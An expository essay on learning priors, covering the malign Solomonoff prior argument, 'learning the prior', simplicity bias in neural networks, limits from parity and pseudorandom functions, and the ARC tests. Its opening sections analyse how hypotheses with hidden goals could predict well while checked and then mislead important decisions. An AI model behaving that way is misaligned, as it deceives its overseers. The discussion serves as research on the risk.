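A dogmatic prior misleads AIXI because someone picked an unusual reference machine. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, might also mislead anyone who relied on it. Some of the programs in the prior simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants could deliberately distort its forecasts. This is known as the malign prior argument.

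### Christiano's argument

Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in detail. It rests on five premises:

1. Some short programs simulate a world with simple laws for long enough that intelligent life evolves and spreads. The prior does not penalise them for their running time.
2. Some inhabitants discover those laws and realise that a short program could produce their world. Whatever a program reads off their world therefore affects the forecasts of anyone, in any world, who uses the prior.
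3. They want to influence those forecasts and are able to. They work out the simplest ways of reading bits from their world, and find out where people use the prior for important decisions.
4. They make the bits match the data those people see until an important decision, and then change them to steer it.
5. At that moment, programs of this kind outweigh the honest program, which simulates the user's own world and reads off the real data.

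Xu gives an example of how people could do this to other worlds. One program simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. People could choose what it prints by moving the iron. That program is too long to have much weight, so a civilisation would look for places that are easier to describe.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then misleads need not be longer than one that only predicts well. The switch to misleading follows from the inhabitants' plans and needs no extra code.

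### Comparing the weights

The fifth premise depends on program lengths that nobody knows. Suppose someone uses the prior to predict what a camera will record, and the lengths are as follows (all the figures are made up):

| Honest program | Bits | Hostile program | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws of our world | 300 | Laws of the other world | 250 |
| Where and how to read the camera | 200 | Where and how to read the output | 50 |
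| | | Chance that the inhabitants try this (1 in 1,000) | 10 |
| | | Choice of this camera from all their targets | 170 |
| **Total** | **500** | **Total** | **480** |

A chance of 1 in 1,000 reduces a program's weight about as much as 10 extra bits of length, so it is entered in the table as 10 bits. The hostile program's total is 20 bits lower, which gives it about a million times as much weight. Both programs predict the camera perfectly until the chosen moment, so the data don't change this ratio before then. If choosing the target took 210 bits instead of 170, the honest program would have a million times as much weight, and the inhabitants would have almost no influence.

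The inhabitants can specify a target in few bits because they ignore most of the possibilities. The honest program has to pick out one camera's location among all the places in its world, including the insides of stars. The inhabitants consider only places where someone uses the prior to decide something important, and they prefer users whose reference machine gives the inhabitants' own world a short program. Xu's guesses imply that these two filters save them 30 to 40 bits.

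One critic objected to Christiano that a program could apply the same filters directly, without simulating any inhabitants who might have a motive to mislead. The critic guessed that this would take about 30 bits, while a program that relies on hostile inhabitants would take about 96, because they have to evolve, guess how a program reads their world, and decide to interfere. On those figures, the harmless program has 2⁶⁶ times as much weight. Neither of them had a way to measure the lengths, but Christiano thought the direct program would be longer, since describing the prior within itself takes more bits than describing a simple world where life evolves.

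The critic also doubted that the inhabitants could know how a program reads their world, since printing a bit leaves no trace inside the simulation. Christiano replied that they could guess and use many channels at once. Wrong guesses would do them little harm, because programs that don't match the camera's early data are ruled out anyway.

The influence of civilisations with different aims might also cancel out. Xu replies that a program's prior weight falls so quickly with its length that the simplest civilisation may dominate, and that rivals could share the influence by each acting only occasionally.

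This is consistent with the theorems about Solomonoff's predictor. Because the honest program takes 500 bits, the predictor's total loss on the camera's data is at most about 500 bits. When the hostile program misleads it, the predictor gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million and loses 20 bits. The bound allows up to 25 such errors, and they can happen at any time. The prior is still universally reliable and universally optimal, but that is little help if a single error can be catastrophic. The errors matter much less if the user can check each important forecast in time to undo a mistake.

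### Why a poor prior can be unsafe

In an essay that accompanies *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020), Christiano later made the more general claim that a system whose prior is worse than ours may come to predict well by relying on hypotheses we would not trust.

Xu and Christiano both imagine a clumsy programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row. For most long tasks, the shortest program in that language first defines a better language and then uses it for the real instructions. An intelligent reasoner inside a prior can play the same role as the better language. For example, it can work out that it must live in a world where reasoners exist, and so ignore most of the programs in a universal prior.

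Suppose the true description of the world takes 500 bits under the system's own prior but only 400 under the reasoner's, and describing the reasoner takes 60 bits. Reaching the true description through the reasoner then takes 460 bits, so this route has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) times as much weight as the direct one. If the designers had used the reasoner's prior from the start, the direct route would have taken 400 bits and had far more weight than the route through the reasoner.

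If a system predicts through such a reasoner, its predictions depend on the reasoner's goals. Many different goals would lead the reasoner to predict well while people are checking, so the data cannot show which goal it has. Once nobody can check, it may pursue a goal that people would find disastrous. Christiano also describes a less dramatic failure, in which a hypothesis does well on questions people can check but badly on harder ones they care about. AI systems meant to help people with those harder questions would then be at a disadvantage against systems with simpler goals.

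A better prior reduces the data a learner needs, and Christiano thinks the choice of prior also affects safety. He extends the worry about hostile hypotheses to neural networks and considers it a serious theoretical obstacle, but he leaves open how much it matters in practice.

### A prior taken from human judgement

Christiano's remedy is to give the system a prior that people would endorse, and that is good enough that no hypothesis inside it can gain by supplying a better one. A text Z sets out background assumptions, such as rules of thumb, estimates and models of how trends continue. People judge how plausible Z is. They also take Z as given and estimate the answer y to individual questions x. A neural network f learns to imitate these estimates, and the system searches for the text that maximises

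$$\log \text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z),$$

where D is a set of past questions with known answers. People, or a network that imitates them, then use the winning text to answer new questions. Nobody has to read all the data, because each estimate concerns one question. The network only has to imitate people on the kinds of question it has trained on, while human judgement applies the lessons of the past to the future.

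*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* gives an example about sorting photos of dogs. Someone who doesn't know what a husky looks like can still judge whether a photo shows one if Z describes the breeds.

The main difficulty, according to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, is representing these background texts. If Z is short enough for a person to read, the forecasts will be roughly human-level at best. Better forecasts might require a Z of trillions of words, which another network would produce piece by piece and which people would have to judge without reading most of it. Christiano suggests letting two AI systems debate a forecast and cite short passages from Z, but it isn't known whether such methods work. The search for Z also has to be nearly as easy as training a network directly, or the safer method will not be competitive.

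A commenter pointed out that rare failures are a further problem. Suppose a network trains on N questions, then answers 10N more, and has a 1/(10N) chance of giving a disastrous answer to each question. For large N, it has about a 90% chance of getting through training without a disastrous answer and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution.

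### Whether a sound reasoner would believe it

Cole Wyeth, who has also worked on AIXI, used to think that believing one lives in a simulation is good reasoning if the evidence favours it, and that it seemed wrong to call this an attack. Wyeth partly retracts this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), after conversations with other researchers.

The Solomonoff prior does not assume that a computer inside the world is making the predictions. The data could come from a dust cloud as easily as from a robot's camera, so a program that models our world directly needs extra bits to specify the camera. A hostile hypothesis that describes simulators who care only about decision-makers can supply much of that information in fewer bits, so it gains weight. People know that anything predicting our world is part of it, so they do not need simulators to explain why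 the data come from a predictor. Wyeth compares the hostile hypothesis to the argument that a thinking God must have made the world because one is unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock.

Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, expects any powerful AI to have the same weakness if it prefers simple explanations and its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations. A commenter doubted that such abstract reasoning would lead a person to do something terrible. Kosoy replied that the reasoning would be more persuasive if the simulation hypothesis explained precise details of physics that nothing else could.

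David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the problem does not depend on Solomonoff's prior. He imagines an honest AI oracle that helps humanity decide whether to fight an alien civilisation or accept its demands. The oracle has to predict which choice the president will approve of ten years later, and ordinary evidence favours fighting. But if the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose creators will make surrender look like the better choice, it will recommend surrender. Even if that belief is reasonable, people outside the simulation get bad advice.

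### Limits on computing time

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that simulated beings could influence the Solomonoff prior but could not predict how people would use it, because no program can compute the prior and so none can simulate anyone who uses it. The beings could simulate people who use a practical substitute, and so predict how they would use it. But they could not influence the substitute, because a practical method would favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe before printing anything useful is extremely slow.

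Speed priors illustrate the second half of this objection. If each doubling of running time adds a one-bit penalty, a simulation that takes 10¹²⁰ steps receives a penalty of about 400 bits on top of its length. An honest simulation of equal size receives the same penalty, so a longer program that computes a quick approximation may receive more prior weight than either simulation.

A commenter replied to nostalgebraist that the inhabitants could reason about a predictor without running it. Similarly, one of ten experts advising a government can often guess whom it will trust without building a copy of it. Xu also cites Evan Hubinger's argument that a speed penalty may not keep slow parts out of a program. A fast program might search for a neural network to do its task, and the search may finish sooner if it accepts a slow network. That network could then use the extra time to pursue its own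 goals.

A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested limiting the length and running time of programs, because the usual error bound still holds relative to the programs that remain. Others replied that a program with its own goals might fit within the limits, and that the bound permits a few well-timed errors.

### Whether decision theory helps

A policy of firmly ignoring simulators might not protect an agent, even though simulators gain nothing from simulating someone who would never give in to them. The agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and it gets that model from its prior. It would experience a hostile hypothesis as an ordinary belief, for example that most of its options will end in disaster.

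An agent can also consider how much its choice would matter under each hypothesis. If a decision would affect a billion times as much outside a simulation as inside one, the agent can act as if it is outside even when the odds against that are a million to one. This works only if the agent already knows what it values. If it is still learning its goals by watching people, a hostile hypothesis could mislead it about whose goals to learn.

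### Wyeth's remaining doubts

Wyeth now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but thinks it relies on strong assumptions about the hostile world. Its laws have to be simple, and intelligent life probably has to evolve there fairly quickly, because a program may need many extra bits to point to a very late time. The inhabitants need a great deal of computing power and a strong desire to influence worlds they can never visit, a desire Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with other civilisations trying to do the same.

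Even if the hostile world meets all these demands, Wyeth does not expect its program to start with much more weight than the alternatives, and thinks the program should lose weight over time. The simulators would interfere at important moments, which Wyeth assumes have short descriptions. Fewer than 2,048 moments can have descriptions of ten bits or less, so such moments eventually become rare, and the predictor should learn that nobody is interfering. Wyeth accepts that this could take many years. Wei Dai argues that the weight might not fall at all, because simulators could keep starting new simulations from the latest undisturbed state.

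The argument remains theoretical. Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, and there is no known case of a simulated civilisation misleading a practical predictor. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign "in practice", and is unsure whether the question matters for AI safety.

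## Neural networks: the priors they have and the problems that defeat them

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so the learners people use must get their preferences from somewhere else. Most of these learners are neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm called gradient descent then repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error.

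A large network can have more weights than training examples and can fit even random labels. It could therefore fit its training data with a vast number of different rules, most of which would do no better than chance on new inputs. Trained networks often do much better than chance, so they must have an inductive bias, although their designers rarely write it down.

### The functions that random weights produce

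In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in a small untrained network. The inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven bits. A function labels each input 0 or 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Mingard and colleagues set the weights at random a hundred million times and recorded which function the network computed each time. A function's prior probability is the share of random settings that produce it.

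To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 labels and used a measure based on the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which gives low values to strings that repeat earlier parts of themselves. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function f with complexity K(f) fell roughly as

$$P(f)\propto 2^{-K(f)},$$

so each extra bit of complexity halves it. But each extra bit also doubles the number of functions, and the two effects cancel. A random network is therefore about equally likely to compute a function of low, medium or high complexity. Under the uniform prior, nearly all the weight is on the most complex functions.

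A slightly weaker bias would not be enough. If the exponent were −0.8K(f), the total weight at each level of complexity would grow by about 15% per bit. Over 128 bits, that compounds to a factor of about 50 million, so a network would nearly always compute a complicated function.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the random weights from a wider distribution. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. They then trained networks with the stronger and the weaker bias on 64 of the 128 inputs, until the networks made no errors on those, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 examples. The networks with the stronger bias made significantly fewer mistakes when the true function was simple. Both kinds did badly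 when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance, as the counting argument for the uniform prior predicts.

Gradient descent might add its own bias to that of the random weights. To check this, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The result closely matched the complexity of the functions that trained networks computed, so most of the preference for simplicity in this small system is present before training starts. Widening the distribution of the weights also led to more errors in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs, but these networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the ability of large language models probably comes from other biases,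 which arise from the training process.

Sterkenburg finds these results interesting but doubts Mingard and colleagues' tentative suggestion that Solomonoff's theory can help to explain them. Lempel–Ziv is one compression method among many, and every predictor favours short descriptions in some code. Sterkenburg therefore sees little meaning in treating Lempel–Ziv complexity as a stand-in for a universal measure. The finding is still informative, because the compression method was invented decades before the experiment and might have been unrelated to the networks' bias. Mingard and colleagues also report similar results with other complexity measures, but none of this makes the bias right for every problem.

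### Whether real data share the bias

A preference for simple functions helps only if the functions people want to learn are simple in the same sense. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that they usually are, and that this is why one type of network can now do work that used to require many specialised methods.

Their evidence about data comes from using trained networks to compress labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a code based on its predictions can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. The full description must also include the network, which they compress as well. For the image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried, the total was far fewer bits than listing the labels directly would take. Labels chosen uniformly at random could almost never be compressed this much.

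In one of their experiments on networks, they generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The language model GPT-3 gave sequences exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for them grew longer, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions. Training on human text could explain this, so they also tested the smaller GPT-2 with random weights. Before seeing any data, it already produced repetitive strings of bits far more often than coin flips would.

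In another experiment, they turned tables about airline delays and ad clicks into images, with one pixel for each column. They then trained a network designed for photographs on these images. It predicted well, even though its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, which was not true here. A mathematical bound based only on the compressed size of the trained network accounted for most of its accuracy.

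Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a program can choose a suitable model for each problem, a choice people often make by hand. If the program picks the best of 100 million models based on 20,000 held-out examples, then with 99% confidence that model's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. This holds for any source of data, as long as the new examples come from the same source.

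Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that networks and real data have this much in common. They ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?", and object to arguments from past success because, by their result, a record of success cannot justify a bias to a learner that started with none. The objection matters more to someone specifying a prior for every problem a general intelligence might meet than to an engineer, who already trusts experience and wants to know whether to try the same network on a new table.

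The data sets are also not a fair sample of the world, because people tend to collect and publish data in which they expect to find a learnable pattern. Few would publish a table of encrypted messages as a prediction problem, although computers produce such messages all the time.

### Parity: a simple rule that gradient descent misses

Gradient descent can fail to learn a rule even when the rule has a short description. Suppose the inputs are random strings of 100 bits, and someone secretly picks a subset of the 100 positions. The label, called the parity of the hidden subset, is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s at those positions and 0 otherwise. A program that computes this label needs only a few instructions plus 100 bits to record the subset. A network with about a hundred units in its middle layer can also compute it exactly, but the right weights are hard to find.

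Let χ_S(x) be +1 if input x has an even number of 1s in subset S, and −1 if the number is odd. Let f(x) be the network's output, and suppose training tries to reduce the average of (f − χ_S)². Take any one weight, and let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes when that weight changes. The gradient for that weight is then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,g(x)]\;-\;2\,\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)],$$

where E is the average over all inputs. The first term is the same whichever subset is the hidden one. All the information about S is in the second term, which measures the correlation between g and the parity.

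Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. One function cannot be strongly correlated with many functions that are uncorrelated with one another. With n bits there are 2ⁿ parities, and the squares of g's correlations with all of them add up to the average of g². The average over subsets is therefore

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_S\big(\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,g(x)]\big)^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(x)^2]}{2^n}.$$

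For n = 100, this makes the second term for a typical subset about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵, times the typical size of g. Measuring an effect that small by averaging over random examples would take about 10³⁰ examples. Networks often use 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding alone would usually hide the effect. The first step of training therefore changes the weights in almost the same way whichever subset is hidden. The second step starts from almost the same weights, so the argument applies again. Michael Kearns proved a general version in 1993 for any learner that receives only approximate averages over the examples instead of the examples themselves.

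The argument is weaker if the learner knows that the subset has only three positions, because that leaves 161,700 candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰. The typical correlation can then be as high as about 0.0025, which a few hundred thousand examples can reveal. The argument also applies only to gradients averaged over many examples. The gradient for a single example depends on that example's label, so it does contain information about the subset. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that training on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if the network and its starting weights are specially designed, but the designer then has to build the algorithm into the network.

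One algorithm that works is Gaussian elimination, the usual school method for solving simultaneous equations. For each position i, let sᵢ be 1 if the position is in the hidden subset and 0 if it is not. Each example then gives an equation in which 1 + 1 counts as 0. Suppose there are three positions, the string 110 has label 1, 011 has label 1, and 010 has label 0. The equations are

$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_2=0,$$

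so the subset consists of the first and third positions. With 100 positions, about 102 random examples are enough on average, and solving the equations takes roughly a million simple steps.

Gradient descent fails here because it has no fast way to find the subsets that fit the examples, not because of the prior. A weighted vote that starts with equal weight on all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets makes at most 100 mistakes, by the bound for voting learners in the threshold game. Counting the votes one subset at a time would take about 10³⁰ steps, but elimination quickly finds the subsets that fit.

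Elimination stops working if the labels contain errors. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. Solving for one position typically means adding up about 50 of the 100 equations, and the sum is correct only if an even number of their labels are wrong. The chance of this is about 0.500007, hardly better than a coin toss. No efficient method is publicly known for finding a hidden parity with this much noise, and the security of some cryptographic systems depends on there being none.

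### Functions that defeat every efficient learner

Cryptography provides targets that are even harder to learn. A pseudorandom function quickly computes an output, here a single bit, from an input and a secret key of, say, 128 bits. It is secure if no efficient program without the key can tell it apart from a function whose outputs are chosen at random, even if the program picks the inputs and sees the outputs. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build such functions from any secure pseudorandom generator. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but much of modern cryptography assumes that they do.

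Under that assumption, no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function noticeably better than chance. Suppose a trained learner could predict the outputs for 51% of new inputs. An attacker could then train it on outputs from an unknown function and test it on 100,000 new inputs. A score near 51% would mean that the function was pseudorandom, because no learner can average better than 50% on a truly random function. The attacker could therefore distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, which contradicts the assumption that the function is secure.

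This proof doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it covers gradient descent, elimination and any other efficient method, whatever its prior. A learner that happened to contain the key would succeed, but the chance of this is negligible if someone picks the key at random after the learner is built.

The no-free-lunch theorems rely on labels that mostly have no short description, and real-world labels may not be like that. But even if the world contains only simple patterns, or only patterns that are quick to compute, an efficient learner is not guaranteed to be able to learn them. A pseudorandom function has a short description and is quick to compute, yet an efficient learner cannot tell its labels from random ones.

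Unlike Putnam's adversary, someone using a pseudorandom function does not have to run the learner or know anything about it. A random key and a program that needs little compute can defeat a far more powerful learner. A single randomly chosen key will almost certainly defeat any efficient learner that people have already built.

With unlimited computing time, the problem is easy. A mixture over all 128-bit keys loses at most 128 bits in total, and slightly more than 128 examples are usually enough to identify the key. Solomonoff's predictor and the speed priors would also learn the function, but all these methods would in effect have to search about 3 × 10³⁸ keys. Their guarantees of universal reliability and optimality still hold, but no efficient program can have them.

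### Models that can write and run code

Current AI models can write and run programs, which gives them a way to solve parity problems when the labels have no noise. Given a few hundred labelled strings, such a model can guess that each label might be the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, write a program for Gaussian elimination, run it, and check the answer on held-out examples. The program finds the subset. Gradient descent was needed only to train the model, which learned about elimination from the many texts that describe it.

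The model's bias is then partly a preference among programs. A model trained on text about elimination can specify the method in a few words, so the method is accessible in Ebtekar and colleagues' sense. The model still has to generate the right kind of rule. If the labels came from a rule that nobody had written about, the model would have to search for a program, and its success would depend on how early the search reached the right one.

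Researchers have also trained networks to carry out programs. Goldblum and colleagues note that a standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each input and can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so it cannot carry out many simple algorithms. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, get around part of this limit. They trained a small transformer to predict each small step in a program's execution, and used software to keep long computations within the available space. The programs are in MicroPy, a simplified language that can still express any computation. Although the network was trained only on random programs with no purpose, it correctly ran programs that people had written, including ones for binary multiplication and for solving logic puzzles. Learning hidden parity is a different task, because the learner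 has to find a program rather than run one it is given.

Running code does not help a model learn pseudorandom functions, because the proof covers every efficient program the model could write. It helps with noisy parity only if the model finds a much better algorithm than those now known.

### Training on the output of random programs

Designers can also try to give a network a universal prior through its training data. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) feed random bits to a universal computer as programs, collect their output, and train a network to predict each symbol from the ones before it. The output therefore comes from the Solomonoff prior, and the network that minimises the average log loss on it is Solomonoff's predictor.

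This approach uses two levels of learning. Training sets the network's weights once, over many programs. The weights then stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new sequence while processing it, much as a mixture predictor comes to rely more on hypotheses that fit the sequence so far. If training worked perfectly, the network would behave like the mixture predictor without storing a list of programs.

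In practice, random programs may be too long, run forever or print endlessly, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limit their length, running time and output. They prove that the predictions approach Solomonoff's as these limits rise. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network able to represent the answer, and a training method that finds it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic. Most random programs also do nothing interesting, but choosing instructions with unequal probabilities made interesting programs 137 times as common in the language the team used. The resulting prior is still universal, as with Sterkenburg's biased coin.

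They tested transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. In some tests, the chance of the next bit depended on a varying number of recent bits. Context tree weighting computes the best possible predictions for such sources exactly, which gives a standard for comparison. The largest transformer and the largest LSTM matched it on 6,000 new sequences of 256 bits. The LSTMs also coped with sequences of 1,024 bits, four times as long as those in training. No exact standard is available for random programs, but larger networks did better on them, and large transformers trained on program output also did well on other prediction tasks. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik and colleagues, 2026) is one later attempt to train without collected data.

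The match with context tree weighting shows that a network can learn to act like one mixture. The mixture over all programs is much larger, and no one can calculate how far a network is from it. Ebtekar and colleagues add that the training data cannot explain all of the networks' success on new sequences. A network trains on only finitely many programs, and the counting argument for the uniform prior allows any behaviour on sequences outside the training data. So the network must have a suitable bias before training. They think that leading AI systems roughly approximate their version of Solomonoff's predictor, while *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view.

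### What a small training gap can hide

No training process is perfect, so a trained network will differ somewhat from the mixture it is meant to imitate. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) ask how much of the mixture's guarantee still holds for such a network. They consider a mixture over many environments (possible sources of sequences) and a trained predictor whose total log loss over a whole sequence drawn from the mixture is, on average, at most η bits higher than the mixture's own. They call η the gap.

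Li and Teng measure a predictor's error in an environment by adding up, over all steps, the squared differences between its forecasts and the true probabilities. For an environment with prior weight w, they prove that

$$\text{total error}\;\le\;1.097\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right),$$

where 1.097 is the rounded value of a constant. With no gap, only the logarithm is left, as in Solomonoff's own bound. The second term grows much faster as the weight shrinks. For a weight of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, a gap of 0.01 bits raises the bound from about 22 to about 11,500.

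| Weight of the environment | Bound with no gap | Bound with a gap of 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵ | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 11 | 22 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 22 | 11,500 |
| 2⁻³⁰ | 33 | 11.8 million |

For an environment drawn at random from the prior, the gap adds at most 0.69η to the expected error, or only about 0.007 in this example. An environment with a prior weight of one in a million can have an error in the thousands and still add about 0.01 to the average.

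Li and Teng construct a predictor that makes errors this large. Their construction uses an environment that always produces the same sequence, and an opening stretch of that sequence that has a small probability q under the mixture. The predictor copies the mixture except after this opening, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next N steps along the sequence. Sequences drawn from the mixture begin with the opening only a fraction q of the time, and each altered forecast then adds at most 1 bit, so the gap is at most qN. In the chosen environment the opening always occurs, and each altered forecast adds 1/2 to the total error.

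If q is one in a million and the gap is 0.01 bits, N can be about 10,000, and the predictor's error in that environment rises by about 5,000. Only about one training sequence in a million would reveal the fault. Li and Teng prove that for the Solomonoff prior there are infinitely many environments where an error of this order is possible, so a better analysis could not remove the η/w term. The construction shows only that a low average loss does not rule out such a predictor, not that ordinary training produces one.

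They also prove a theorem for cases between the average and the worst. Suppose the people using a predictor meet environments with different probabilities from those in training, but none is more than C times as common as before. Compared with an ideal predictor for the new probabilities, the trained one has an extra expected error of at most

$$\ln 2\,\Big(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\Big)^2.$$

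For C = 1, nothing has changed, and the bound is the average-case bound. For C = 1,000 and a gap of 0.01 bits, the bound is about 28. If users meet only a single environment whose training weight was 2⁻²⁰, C is 2²⁰ and the bound is about 7,900, somewhat better than the 11,500 from the first theorem.

This suggests putting more of the rare but important problems in the training data. If they make up a tenth of the training sequences, C is at most 10 when users meet only those problems, however rare they were originally. The extra error is then at most about 3, assuming the gap stays at 0.01 bits on the new mixture. Li and Teng offer the result as a reason to use targeted or synthetic training data. But designers have to know in advance which rare problems will matter, and the added data give other problems a smaller share of the weight.

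The gap also makes the choice of reference machine more important. For exact Solomonoff predictors, changing the machine adds at most the length of an interpreter to the total loss, but this guarantee does not cover a trained approximation. Suppose each of two machines can imitate the other with a 20-bit interpreter. If a network approximates one machine's predictor and the environments follow the other machine's prior, Li and Teng's bound contains a term of about 4²⁰η, where η is the gap. For a gap of 0.01 bits, this term is around 10 billion.

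Putnam's proof limits these theorems further. If a network's gap from the Solomonoff mixture stayed finite over sequences of unlimited length, its total error would be finite in every computable environment, so it would learn every computable sequence. But a trained network is a computer program, and no program can learn them all. Its gap must therefore grow without limit as the sequences get longer. A small gap is possible only up to some fixed length, or for a mixture that leaves out some computable patterns.

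## Human priors, the ARC tests and the dispute over "general" intelligence

No learner that people can build can learn every computable pattern. A designer might therefore give up on universality and build in the assumptions people start with, so that the machine can at least learn what people can. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a list of those assumptions and published a set of puzzles that require only those.

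### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet objected to judging a machine by its skill, because designers can buy skill at a task with built-in rules or more training data. A chess program may play superbly and be no use for anything else. Chollet instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\text{skill reached}\times\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

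to the score, and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the training examples cover. Priors are the relevant information the system had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it took from its data. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at an equally difficult game. If one needed 200 bits of priors and experience together and the other needed 800, the first scores four times as high.

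Chollet defined these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can compute them exactly, and their values depend on the choice of reference machine. A practical test has to control for priors in some other way. Chollet therefore used puzzles that require only what nearly everyone knows, so that people and machines can start on roughly equal terms.

The list of priors comes from developmental psychology. Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler proposed that human thought builds on a few systems that appear early in childhood. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), they described four main systems, for objects, actions, numbers and space, and considered a fifth for social life. Later work extended the list to six. Chollet's version has four groups:

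- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect one another by contact.
- Some things act in pursuit of goals.
- Small collections can be counted, compared and sorted by size.
- Shapes can be moved, turned, reflected, scaled, joined or placed inside one another.

### A small puzzle

The puzzles form the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input.

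Here is a made-up example on a black five-by-five grid. In the first pair, the input has a red shape of three touching squares and a single blue square. In the output, the red shape turns green and nothing else changes. In the second pair, the input has a blue shape of four squares and a red shape of two, and the blue shape turns green. The test input has a blue shape of four squares and two separate red shapes, one of three squares and one of two.

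Most people would probably turn the blue shape green, on the rule that the largest object changes colour. Both pairs also fit the rule that the colour covering the most squares, apart from the background, turns green. On the test grid, that rule would change both red shapes, since red covers five squares and blue only four. A person tends to see three objects and compare their sizes. A program that represents the grid only as 25 coloured squares has no basis for choosing the first rule over the second. ARC grids use ten colours, so a grid of this size has 10²⁵ possible answers, and a uniform prior over all rules would make them all equally likely.

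Solving the puzzle requires a notion of an object and the ability to compare small numbers, but no language or knowledge of the world. The puzzle is fair only to solvers who share those notions. Someone could write a grid puzzle in which the colour of one square depends on the parity of a hidden subset of the others. The core-knowledge priors wouldn't help solve it, and people would do badly on it too. ARC leaves such puzzles out by design, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a learner has a universal prior in any of the three senses.

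### How the tests fell

The first public contest took place in 2020. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that the best entries mostly searched for programs, often in a small language designed for the puzzles, and that scores then improved only gradually for several years. Such a language might include commands like "find the largest object" or "reflect this shape", so its designers had written much of the human prior into it by hand.

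Large language models also did poorly at first. They improved greatly once they could reason about each puzzle before answering. Models that answered without such reasoning still did badly on the original test in early 2026.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, appeared in 2025. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the contest. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover the rules and the goal.

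The table gives the best scores as of early December 2026. The scores for contest entries come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Most of the scores for general-purpose models come from *Results*, a table kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Version | Best contest entry in 2026 | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | no contest | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 91.25% | 95.8% |
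| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 72.56% | 81.2%, or 100% with an adapter |

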